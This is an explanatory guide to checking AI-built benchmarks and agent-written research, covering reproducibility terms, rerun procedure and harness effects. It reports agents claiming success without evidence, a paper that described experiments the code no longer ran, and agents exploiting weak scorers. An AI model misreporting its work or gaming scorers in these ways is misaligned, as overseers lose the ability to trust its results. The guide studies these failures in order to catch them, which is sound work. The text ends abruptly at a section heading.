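# Reproducing and independently validating AI-built benchmarks and agent-generated research

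## What is being checked, and what it means to reproduce it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command shell or a web browser, and chooses each step itself. Agents now do work that researchers used to do by hand, including writing tests for other AI systems, running experiments and writing papers about them. Often one system produces the code, the scores and the interpretation of the scores, so anyone who wants to rely on the result needs an independent way to check it.

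### A benchmark built by agents

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) had an agent build coding benchmarks for five groups of developers at Meta. The agent writes a query that selects finished code changes from the company's history. Each change becomes a task in which a second agent gets the change's title and summary, starts from the code as it stood before, and has to write the change itself. A language model, GPT-5.5, scores each attempt from 0 to 100 by comparing it with what the engineers wrote, and an attempt that clears a threshold passes. The building agent then runs four models of known relative strength on the tasks. If the stronger models do not pass clearly more often, it edits the query, the prompt or the threshold and tries again. It may not change the grader or the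 expected order of the models, since it could then satisfy its own checks by tuning the measurement.

At Meta, the tasks were real engineering work. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), the agents also design the tasks. Five different agents each tried to build a new benchmark that would rank models the way an established one does. They had the scores of seven models to work from, and three models were held back to test the result.

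A benchmark for agents has five parts, whether people or AI built it. The task is the instruction given to the agent under test. The environment is everything outside the code that the result depends on: operating system, libraries, hardware, network, outside services and stored files. The reference answer is a solution the builders consider correct, and the scorer is the test, program or model that turns an agent's output into a score. *SkillsBench* (2026) packages these four parts for every task and admits a task only after its reference answer passes its scorer. The leaderboard is the published table of scores. Each score is for a model together with its harness, the program that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it on the tasks.

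Any of these can fail, and many have in benchmarks built by people. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ask for task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question) and outcome validity (a good score means the agent succeeded). τ-bench, a test of customer service, includes airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent could read them. For SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues, Zhu and colleagues cite work that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong because the tests accepted faulty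 repairs.

The parts of a task can each look fine and still not fit together, which is why *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) treats each task as a coupled system. Meta's benchmarks had this problem. Engineers there reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an attempt for lacking details, such as item priorities, that were in the engineers' own change but not in the task description. The description was readable, the reference answer was real production code, and the grader compared the attempt with that answer as instructed.

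A living benchmark is one whose tasks, scorer or data change after release. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the maintainers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and reset the time and computing resources that agents get. Benchmarks like this need continued repair because errors in their tasks are hard to spot. The median task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, according to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. Environments also change without any action by the maintainers, because the outside software they depend on changes. Each score therefore needs a version number, which the maintainers assign according to how much of the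 old results the new version invalidates.

### A research result produced by agents

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some systems do far more than this definition requires. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent about 7,300 words of instructions that named no topic. The agent had twelve hours to find a question, run the study on a laptop and write a paper, then two more hours to respond to a review. Five runs produced five papers. Each paper came with the plans the agent committed before the experiments, a record of every claim with its evidence and every call to another model, and one command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures.

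Validation covers every step from the question through the data, code and scores to the claim in the abstract. That claim can be wrong even when the numbers are right. Fujimura's reviewer, a model from a different company than the research agent's, recomputed the results in every first draft from its records, and the problems it found were ones of interpretation. Ding and colleagues list other ways a claim can go wrong: a weak baseline (the method that the new one has to beat), a run nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

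### Repeat, reproduce, replicate

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, ACM currently defines a result as repeatable if a researcher can reliably obtain it again from their own computation. It is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the author's own artifacts, meaning the software, scripts and data made for the study or generated by it. It is replicable if an independent group can obtain it with artifacts they developed completely independently.

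In 2020 ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" on the recommendation of a standards body, to match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). But definitions still vary across science. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. This leaves a gap that matters for computational work, because someone who writes new code for the same public data set has replicated the result in ACM's sense but has neither reproduced nor replicated it in the Academies' sense.

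| What the checker does | ACM since 2020 | ACM before 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs their own computation again | repeat | repeat | reproduce |
| Runs another team's code on its data | reproduce | replicate | reproduce |
| Writes new code for the same public data | replicate | reproduce | no term |
| Writes new code and collects new data | replicate | reproduce | replicate |

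Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the confusion over terms to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who was among the first to worry about whether computations could be repeated. Claerbout used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same input, which he thought a clerk could do. In analytical chemistry, the word already meant agreement between different laboratories using the same method, which is a harder test. The confusion has continued despite several attempts to end it. For example, *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies. When somebody reports that a result "reproduced", it is worth asking which of the original files they used.

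None of these definitions generally requires identical numbers. The earlier version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires results to agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and any differences must not change the main claims. The National Academies expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement in many cases, but only when the data, code and conditions are the same.

### Four levels of check

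An invented example will show what different checks can catch. An agent is told to compare two methods for answering questions about contracts with a language model. It takes 500 questions from a public set, writes the code and runs both methods. Method A gets 71% right and method B 63%, and the agent reports that A beats B by 8 points.

The easiest check is to regrade, which means applying a scorer to the saved answers without running anything else. Using the agent's own scorer only tests whether the table follows from the answers, which can expose a mistyped figure or a dropped row. The checker can find more by writing a new scorer. Suppose the agent's scorer accepts any answer that contains the reference text, and method A tends to write long answers that list several possibilities. A stricter scorer might then remove five of the eight points. Regrading cannot detect errors made before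 the answers were produced, and it requires the answers to have been saved. Shahidi and colleagues had not stored the code that their agents wrote, so they had to rerun the models on 56 tasks before they could try other graders.

The next level is to run the released code again on a fresh machine, with only what the authors declared. This immediately exposes a missing file or a number that came from an earlier version of the code. Running the code several times also shows how much the gap between the methods varies by chance, perhaps from 3 points to 9. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. If the code cuts every contract to its first 2,000 words for method B but leaves the contracts whole for method A, the rerun still returns 71 and 63, even though the comparison is unfair. The single command in Fujimura's records falls a little short of this level because it makes no calls to AI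 models and instead uses their stored answers from the study.

One can also rerun the agent from the same instructions in an empty workspace, so that it makes its own choices about data and writes new code. If ten such runs put A ahead by anything from −2 to 8 points, with most near 2, then the published figure, at the high end of that range, was either lucky or selected. Human research has almost no equivalent to this check, because a scientist can't forget a study and start over. A rerun takes about as many resources as the original work, and one round of building at Meta took some 480 agent runs. Reruns also miss errors in the instructions and habits of the model. For example, a model that tends to shorten long documents may do so in all ten runs. Fujimura found such habits during development, when two runs of the same model, neither of which could see the other, produced seven matching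 pairs of candidate research questions. Running a different model on the same instructions helps reveal these habits.

The most demanding check is to reimplement the work from its written description, without looking at the code. The agent's paper does not mention cutting the contracts, so the new code does not cut them, method B's score rises to 70% and the advantage nearly disappears. The checker then has to compare the two programs to find out whether the description left out something legitimate or the original is wrong. If the new code runs on the same 500 questions, any errors in their reference answers also go unchecked. A checker can also reimplement only part of the code. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, delete chosen functions from published code and have agents rewrite them from the paper. A checker who distrusts only the part that loads the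 contracts could do the same by hand.

Under ACM's definitions, an outsider reproduces a result by regrading with the original scorer or running the released code, and replicates it by reimplementing the work. Rerunning the agent fits neither term neatly, because it uses the authors' instructions but generates new code.

This also applies to benchmarks. A checker can regrade the answers behind a leaderboard, rerun the same models on the released tasks, have the agent that built the benchmark build it again, or write a separate benchmark for the same ability. When a task changes, Terminal-Bench's maintainers follow the same order, from least work to most. They reuse old results if they can, regrade if they must, and rerun agents only as a last resort.

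### One mistake, four steps

In the contract example, the agent shortened the contracts early on to get around a length error, and the run then finished cleanly. The scorer, which receives only the answers, correctly marked B's poor answers as poor. The write-up states that both methods read the same contracts, because nothing in the agent's notes contradicts this. The code, run, scores and text all agree, but their agreement confirms very little because each step took its input from the one before.

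Suppose four people examine the four steps separately, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the error. All four will overlook it about one time in 600 (0.2⁴). If a single system handles all four steps and its oversights come from one mistaken belief, the probability stays near 20%. Real cases lie between the two.

Shahidi and colleagues scored one set of attempts twice, once with their normal grader and once with a grader that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. The normal grader passed 64–73% of the attempts, depending on the model, and the account-only grader passed 90–96%. Both graders ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking would not have revealed the second grader's leniency. The sample was only about 50 tasks and the normal grader is a language model, so the gap is not a count of true errors, but it suggests that an agent's own account is a poor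 basis for a score.

The tests inside a benchmark can inherit a mistake in the same way. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a model writes the tests for each task from a reference solution. Two trials then screen the tests. The reference solution must pass every test, and doing nothing must fail every test. These trials catch many broken tests, but they cannot catch a wrong reference solution because the model wrote the tests from it.

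The obvious remedy is to split up the work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent computes the scores on data the working agent never had, using a standard evaluator instead of the working agent's code. Splitting the work only helps if the parties are really separate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude models designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction, and gpt-6-astra, a model from another company, reviewed them. But gpt-6-astra was also one of the systems being measured and had supplied some of the ratings. The paper tells readers to treat the claims that rank gpt-6-astra against its rivals as self-assessment. It also warns that "a fix written to satisfy a reviewer is itself an unreviewed claim," which applies to any agent that revises its work after review.

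*Anchor* (2026) addresses the opposite problem. When different authors write the instruction, the environment, the solution and the scorer, the pieces contradict one another and the scorer fails, so Anchor generates all of them from one specification. This removes the contradictions, but an error in the specification can spread to every piece. Anchor guards against this with a separate mathematical solver that certifies the best possible solution. In 16,159 trials, no agent found a valid solution that beat the certified one. Generating the pieces from one source seems right for consistency, as long as somebody then tests them against an independent source.

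Human research has nearly all of these problems. A doctoral student working alone also writes the code, runs it, scores it and reports it, and can carry the same mistaken belief through every step. Published code often fails when other people try to use it. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers in a 2022 reproduction challenge could be fully reproduced from their code and data, and that for six of them talking to the authors did not help. *Achieving reproducibility in the innovation process* cites a 2016 survey of 1,575 scientists, most of whom had at some point failed to reproduce a result. People also wrote the faulty scorers in τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

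Using agents mostly changes how independent a second opinion is. Two copies of one model are more likely than two doctoral students to share blind spots, and a popular model's tendencies can affect many studies at once. One advantage for the checker is that software can log every step, tool call and output as it happens, but most systems don't release these logs. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code and 38% released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

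## Collect the records before rerunning anything

The records that come with a result determine whether an outsider can regrade it, rerun it or only reimplement it from its description. Asking for everything at the start is best, because authors lose files, and because a checker who reruns first and gets a different number can't find out why without the records.

### What to ask for

The table lists eleven records and the question you can answer with each one. The last column applies them to the invented contract study, where the agent reported that method A beats method B by 8 points after cutting the contracts short only for B. A dependency is outside software that the code uses, and pinning it means recording its exact version. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so reusing it gives the same random choices.

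| Record | Question it answers | In the contract study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claims | What has to be true? | A beats B by 8 points on these 500 questions |
| Code | What did the computer do? | The line that cuts B's contracts to 2,000 words |
| Data | Which examples went in, and what came out? | The 500 questions and every saved answer |
| Pinned dependencies | Which versions of outside software ran? | The library that splits the contracts into words |
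| Seeds | Which random choices did the code make? | The draw that picked the 500 questions |
| Traces | What happened, and in what order? | The length error and the agent's way around it |
| Prompts | What instructions did the models get? | Whether A's prompt had more tuning than B's |
| Model versions | Which models ran? | Whether A and B used the same one |
| Number of attempts | How many results did the authors have? | Whether 8 points came from one run or ten |
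| Selection rule | Why did they report this one? | Whether they chose it before seeing the scores |
| Human interventions | What did people decide or repair? | Whether a person suggested the 2,000-word limit |

The first record to collect is a written statement of the exact claims. If the authors claim only that A is better, they can count a rerun in which A leads by 1 point as a success.

Seeds are less useful for agents than for ordinary programs. A seed fixes the random choices in the study's own code, but it usually can't fix the output of a model that runs on a company's servers. The trace is then the only record of what the model produced, so it should come from the harness rather than from the agent's own summary.

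The records should include both the number of attempts and the rule for choosing which one to report, because the best of ten runs usually looks better than a typical one. The count has to include runs that crashed or that somebody stopped.

### What authors release

Few systems come with all of this. Ding and colleagues searched for work from 2023 to June 2026, screened 125 candidates and kept 35 that fitted their definition of an autonomous research agent. They coded 26 of these from the full text, of which 24 were working systems, one was a study and one was a position paper. Five of the 24 work on physical problems such as chemistry and materials, and serve as a contrast to the systems that do AI research.

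One person coded each system on seven points: the stages of research it carries out, its level of autonomy, how its authors judged the output, what they released, where people step in, how they checked that results were new, and whether they disclosed the number of attempts and the selection rule. Of the systems, 83% release code, 71% release prompts, and 67% disclose how the reported result was selected. Only nine (38%) release seeds or traces, and only nine report any check for novelty. Leaving out the five contrast systems barely changes the figure for seeds and traces (8 of 19). That figure counts systems that released either one, so the share that released traces is lower. For example, ResearchAgent, which proposes research ideas, released seeds but no traces.

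Ding and colleagues treat their less clear-cut figures as directional. A second coder checked ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released artifacts, 60% for novelty checks, 60% for selection and 50% for autonomy. The 90% is weak support for the release figures because the second coder read only the abstracts, which, according to the survey, rarely mention released code, seeds or traces. The release figures are probably still the most reliable, since anyone can see whether a file is there. The team didn't test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems with working public code could be well below 83%.

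The survey includes a reviewer checklist that matches each disclosure to the failure it addresses and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. The seven coded points follow the same logic. Seeds and traces address runs that nobody can reproduce, the attempt count and selection rule address results picked afterwards, and a stated novelty check guards against old ideas presented as new. The evaluation method shows whether anything besides another language model judged the output. The stages, autonomy level and human entry points show how much of the work the agent did. The coding has no separate entry for data, dependencies or model versions, so a checker using these seven points should add them.

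### Why an agent's report of success is not evidence

An agent reports on its own work, and its claims of success often go into the paper unchecked. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. Five of the system's 12 proposed experiments failed to run. One study was meant to test a method under several settings. After later edits the code tested only one, but the paper still described them all. Another study aimed to make training more efficient. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but the paper reported improved training efficiency because accuracy had gone up.

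Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, checked whether evidence supported agents' reports of success. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were told to reflect on and criticise their own work. They reported success on all eight of their short tasks, such as training an image model or exporting a chart. Chen then looked for evidence in MLflow, a program that logs machine-learning runs, and found none for any task.

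Logging to MLflow was optional in this setup, so despite the zero, the agents may have done some of the work without leaving a record where Chen looked. The result still shows that agents will report success without leaving anything a reader could check.

EviBound, the system Chen proposes, has one gate before a run and another after it. Before any code runs, the agent submits a contract that lists the run's identifier, the files it will produce, the metrics with their allowed ranges, and the status the run must end in. The approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD", and three reviewing agents must each approve with a confidence of at least 0.7. After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow to check that the run exists and finished, and that every promised file is there. If the contract requires it, the gate also checks that the metrics fall within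 their ranges. A failed task can go back for repair at most twice at each stage, and only claims that pass are included in the report.

With both gates, seven of the eight tasks passed, and the approval gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders. Chen also ran a version with only the verification gate and counted two of its eight tasks as false claims. In one, the contract specified eight metrics but the run logged five. In the other, the contract had a placeholder for the run's identifier. The verification gate rejected both, so neither false claim would have reached a reader. Chen concluded that both gates are necessary, but the case studies suggest that the verification gate stops the false claims after the run, while the approval gate mainly prevents wasted runs.

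The evidence is also thin. Each version ran only once per task. Chen argues that once is enough because a logged run either exists or doesn't, but an agent may log its work in one run and not in the next. One table shows five tasks passing with the verification gate alone, and another shows six. The paper describes the same task as loading a set of photographs in one place, training a model to read digits in another, and recovering from an import error in a third. Chen promises the logs "upon publication", but the paper does not link to them, so readers cannot check the runs behind these numbers.

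The second gate is still worth copying, since it takes little work and checks a record instead of relying on the agent's word. But the contract study would pass it, because the run finished, the results file exists, and 71 and 63 are plausible percentages, so somebody still has to check that the evidence supports the claim.

### Tracing each claim to its source

Under the standard Rasheed and colleagues propose, a research agent is auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewer gets the agent's report, the sources it cites, and a graph that links each claim to its sources through the agent's reasoning steps. Each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". An ordinary log might show that the agent opened a paper, but not which sentence of the report relies on it.

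The standard has four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that have a complete path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim. Each pair of a claim *c* and a cited source *s* gets a score *v(c, s)* from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source implies the claim. The pair counts if its score is above a threshold chosen for the field.
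- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim from a representative sample.

Suppose the report on the contract study makes ten claims. Nine trace back to stored answers or published papers. The tenth, that A wins because it handles long documents better, traces to neither, so coverage is 9/10, or 0.9. The nine traceable claims have twelve citations in total. A checker scores each claim-citation pair, and nine of the twelve score above the threshold of 0.5, so soundness is 9/12, or 0.75.

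Both numbers look good, but the claim without a source is the one readers would remember. The formulas give every claim equal weight, so a checker should name the claims that failed as well as giving the fractions. The authors can also raise soundness to 1.0 by deleting the three bad citations, and coverage stays at 0.9 as long as each affected claim has another source. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts that the report disclosed, so nobody can calculate it until someone has found all the conflicts.

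It also helps to write out what each fraction counts. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their measures with a short report that scores 0.25 for soundness. The caption describes this score as one valid citation out of four, but the text describes it as one traceable claim out of four, even though the report makes only three claims.

Under their definition, a system fails if a reviewer has to rerun experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs. The rule matters because most papers will never be checked if every check takes as much work as the one on The AI Scientist's efficiency study. The people who found the problem in that study spent hours tracing through code and logs, which Rasheed and colleagues compare to the effort of doing the research in the first place.

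### An example of a full package

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents search for solutions that a program can check. Over six days in October 2026, the system worked on fourteen problems, mostly in mathematics and computing, for about $180 in model usage. For each published result, a public archive holds the solution, the program that verifies it, the task text the agents received, their notebooks and their search code. It also holds a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.

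One result is a circuit of 44 gates that prepares a particular quantum state. Anyone can verify it in a few seconds with one command, without running an agent. Ganesan states that rerunning a session will produce different proposals, and reports only one sequence of sessions per problem. This matters much more for claims about the system, such as how often it succeeds, than for the circuit, whose correctness doesn't depend on how it was found.

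For those claims, the paper reports 104 recorded runs, of which 39 improved on the solution they started from, 58 matched it, two did worse and five produced nothing valid. Three more runs disappeared before anyone could score them. Eight of the 39 improvements came wholly or partly from flaws in the scorers that Ganesan later fixed. The counts come from the system's event logs, which the paper does not list among the archive's contents. An outsider can therefore check the circuit but may not be able to check the success rate. Ganesan had also not yet deposited a chip design or the records of three sessions that ran without human help.

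The paper describes specifically what people did, and any later claim that the agents worked autonomously will depend on those details. Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and updated the agents' notes between sessions. In one case, the agents tried to write a quantum state as a sum of fewer than twelve simpler ones. They found nothing in the first session. Ganesan then rewrote the search strategies by hand, and the agents found a sum of ten in the next session.

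The notebook header from that session still lists the answer as eleven because the agent wrote it before finding the better solution. A checker should go by the solution file, since an agent's account is poor evidence that something worked. The notebooks are still worth reading because they can help show what went wrong. In two of the four incidents where agents exploited a weak scorer, they had described the exploit in a notebook or a final message before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

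A claim to have beaten a record also needs the source and date of the old record. In one session without human help, an agent took 215 as the record size for a certain error-correcting code. A second agent, assigned to audit the task, found a public leaderboard that already listed 223. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a public code and reported it as new.

### When the record is complete and the run is wrong

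Another of these sessions shows why a full record can't replace a test. The task was to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The best known network for 31 inputs uses 180 comparisons. An agent wrote the scorer and entered the score range backwards, so larger networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the best known network scored 0.455, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364.

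The system tested this scorer on eight cases with known answers. An auditing agent then tried 23 ways to fool it, and after the search another agent checked the final network without seeing the scorer. None of these checks found the mistake. The agent that wrote the report noticed two different figures for the same score, 0.545 and 0.4545, but did not work out why they differed. The search never found a network with 179 comparisons. If it had, the system would have kept the network in its files and reported no improvement.

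Rasheed and colleagues' measures would probably not have caught this. The report claimed a tie at 180 comparisons, and that claim traced back to a valid network and was easy to check. An exact rerun would not have helped either, because the same scorer would have returned the same scores. The mistake shows up when someone gives the scorer a better result and the score falls. Ganesan now plans to add this test, which takes seconds but requires running the scorer.

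The standard makes more sense if "effort" means the time of the person checking. One of Ganesan's agents took 42 minutes to find a quantum state with a useful property, and proving in exact arithmetic that the state has the property takes about 45 minutes of processor time. Measured that way, checking takes as much effort as producing. But the person checking only has to run one command, and the proof is some of the strongest evidence in the archive.

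Some claims are also about what would happen if the work ran again. Ganesan's agents designed a small language model whose reported score comes from a single training run, and no record of that run can show how much the score would change in a second one. A system shouldn't fail an audit because a claim like this needs a rerun, but it is reasonable to expect records that let a checker settle most claims by reading and identify the ones that need a new run.

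## Rerun the work outside its original environment

When the records cannot settle a claim, the work needs to be rerun, preferably on a fresh machine. By the time an agent finishes a study, the original machine holds packages the agent installed along the way, saved logins, and files from earlier attempts. The code may depend on any of these without anyone having written it down. On a fresh machine, most of these hidden dependencies show up as errors.

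### The procedure

1. Freeze the release. Download everything once, record a checksum of each file, and compare the checksums with any that the authors published. If they don't match, or if the same link returns different files a week later, the release may not be the version behind the paper.

2. Start a blank machine. Use a new virtual machine or a container (an isolated space with its own files and software) that holds an operating system, the programming language and little else. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, reset their machines to the same 91 packages between tests, because otherwise a project might run only thanks to something the previous one left behind. A blank machine can also be too new. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a benchmark task about a bug from 2019 in a program called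 jq. The task's environment contained a later jq without the bug, so the agent couldn't reproduce it.

3. Install only what the authors declared. Follow their instructions literally, and don't add a package because the code obviously needs it. Failure here is usually an error message: two packages need incompatible versions of a third, or the program stops at an import it can't find. Log every repair. When the installation works, save the full list of installed packages with their versions.

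4. Cut network access where the work allows it. If the study calls a model on a company's servers, leave that connection open and block the rest. A connection error or a program that hangs then reveals an outside service that nobody declared. If the run finishes but the score drops, the agent may have been finding answers online.

5. Regrade the saved outputs with the released scorer before producing any new ones. If the contract study's 71% and 63% don't come back, the fault is in the scorer, its environment, the saved answers or the published table, and rerunning the models won't find it.

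6. Execute the code. Begin with an empty output folder and no caches, so that every number has to come from this run. A crash is easy to see. Quieter signs of failure are a run that takes seconds when the original took hours, or new calls to a model that return exactly the old answers.

7. Vary one part of the environment at a time. Change the machine, a library version, the memory limit, the harness or the model, and keep everything else fixed. The claim fails here if it holds under only one setting. If A's lead over B shrinks from 8 points to 3 after the checker has changed both the library and the memory limit, nobody can tell which one was responsible.

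### Why agent-built projects break elsewhere

Vangala and colleagues measured how often agents' code runs as delivered. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini the same 100 prompts (40 for Python, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java). Each prompt asked for all dependencies with their versions and for a project that would be "100% reproducible" on a clean machine. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

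Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Ordinary bugs such as wrong file paths caused 50, and 16 projects were too malformed to process. Four failed because of conflicts with the system, and the other 15 had various problems, including incompatible package versions. Fourteen of the 95 started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

The paper's figures for undeclared packages are less reliable. It reports that projects load on average 13.5 times as many packages as they declare, but one of its charts shows 2.5 times for Python, 1.0 for JavaScript and 9.5 for Java, and no average of those numbers can equal 13.5. It also gives the share of projects that left out a package as 13% in one place and 4.3% (13 of 300) in another.

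Two of the same researchers, Vangala and Malik (2026), later studied the environment in more detail in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. They gave three agents 50 tasks in each of four languages, which made 600 projects, and then ran every task twice more with Claude Code, for 1,000 runs in total. Each project started in a container with little beyond the language's basic tools. If a project failed, the researchers passed the error message back to the agent, up to ten times. None of the tasks needed an outside service or a login.

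After these repairs, 94–100% of projects ran for every agent and language. On the first attempt, the rate ranged from 18% (Claude in Java) to 96% (Claude in JavaScript). The two studies differ sharply on which agents do well in which languages. The first-attempt rate for Claude's Java projects was 80% in the earlier study and 18% in the later one, and the rate for Gemini's Python projects fell from 100% to 32%. The tasks differed, the models may have too, and the later prompts also asked for exact versions of indirect dependencies, which gave the agents more chances to make mistakes. The rates are therefore a poor guide to any particular agent, but both studies suggest a checker should expect to make repairs.

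The later study also shows how assumptions about the machine get into the code. C++ programs often rely on libraries installed with the operating system instead of with the project. On the first attempt, 32 of Claude's 50 C++ projects failed, 28 of them because they needed a system library, such as OpenSSL, that the container didn't have. The same problem caused 5 of Codex's 28 failures and none of Gemini's 10. The agents fixed all of these failures once they saw the error.

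Claude also chose different packages when it repeated a task. Its three runs never all declared the same set for any task in any language. Even ignoring version numbers, two runs shared on average only 7% (JavaScript) to 14% (Java) of the packages that either had declared. For Python, the three runs together named 5.5 packages per task on average, and only 0.2 appeared in all three. A checker therefore can't replace a lost dependency list by asking the agent to write the project again. And when a checker reruns the agent from its original instructions, the environment changes along with the code, so either could explain a different result.

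The agent's original package list may be a poor record of what ran. Vangala and Malik traced which package files each program opened. In JavaScript, about 49% of the listed packages never loaded, and about 62% of the packages that did load were not on the list. Installers add packages that other packages need, so the list worth saving is the one made after installation. The tracing can't detect C++ libraries that the compiler builds into the program, so the C++ figures for this comparison mean little.

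Both studies tested programs written on request, whereas research code has usually run at least once and produced a result. It should therefore have fewer plain bugs, and leftovers on the agent's machine should matter more. Suppose the agent in the contract study converted the contracts from PDF to text and cached the text. If the release leaves out the cache, the code converts the contracts again, perhaps with a newer converter that drops tables, which would change both scores. If the release includes the cache, the code skips the conversion, so the rerun doesn't test that step.

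A stored password or access key causes a similar problem, because the code works for the agent but fails with an authorisation error for everyone else. This is easy to spot unless the agent wrote the code to carry on after errors, in which case the scorer may receive empty answers and mark them wrong.

Live services can change while every file in the release stays the same. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice. Services that pass requests on to several companies may also serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two models, which broke several agents that Kapoor and colleagues were testing. A checker should record the date of each call along with the model's name.

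### How the harness and the machine change the score

Kapoor and colleagues built a common harness to compare agents under the same conditions. It launches agents on hundreds of virtual machines, logs every call to a model and records the cost. They used it for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had been run with the same agent design on four or more of these models.

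Some parts of the harness still varied because most benchmarks came with their own scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues' term for the prompts, tools and control logic. The scaffold made a large difference to the results. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published computations, a scaffold written for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so a rerun that swaps scaffolds could reverse a ranking.

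ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

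Those two figures are each harness's best score, and they come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at the highest setting to 80 at "low". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, that model scored 7.8% in the official harness.

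Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure a model with the features its maker designed for it. A checker who gets 63% with the Standard harness therefore hasn't refuted the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter. But the Provider Adapter is harder to audit because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so the trace leaves out part of what the model relied on.

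A machine's resource limits can change a benchmark score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the score rose 6 points and the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

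Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. At three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors had fallen to 2.1%, but the change in score was small enough to be chance, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. When the limit was removed entirely, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many data-science packages, and a tight memory limit ends these attempts before the models have written any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's built-in tools, which takes far less memory.

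The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic tested only its own models rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks state the resources each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system stops the task. It also recommends that readers doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to set the limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure this formally. Spreading a rerun over several days would help average out this variation.

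### Did not run, differed, or agreed for the wrong reason

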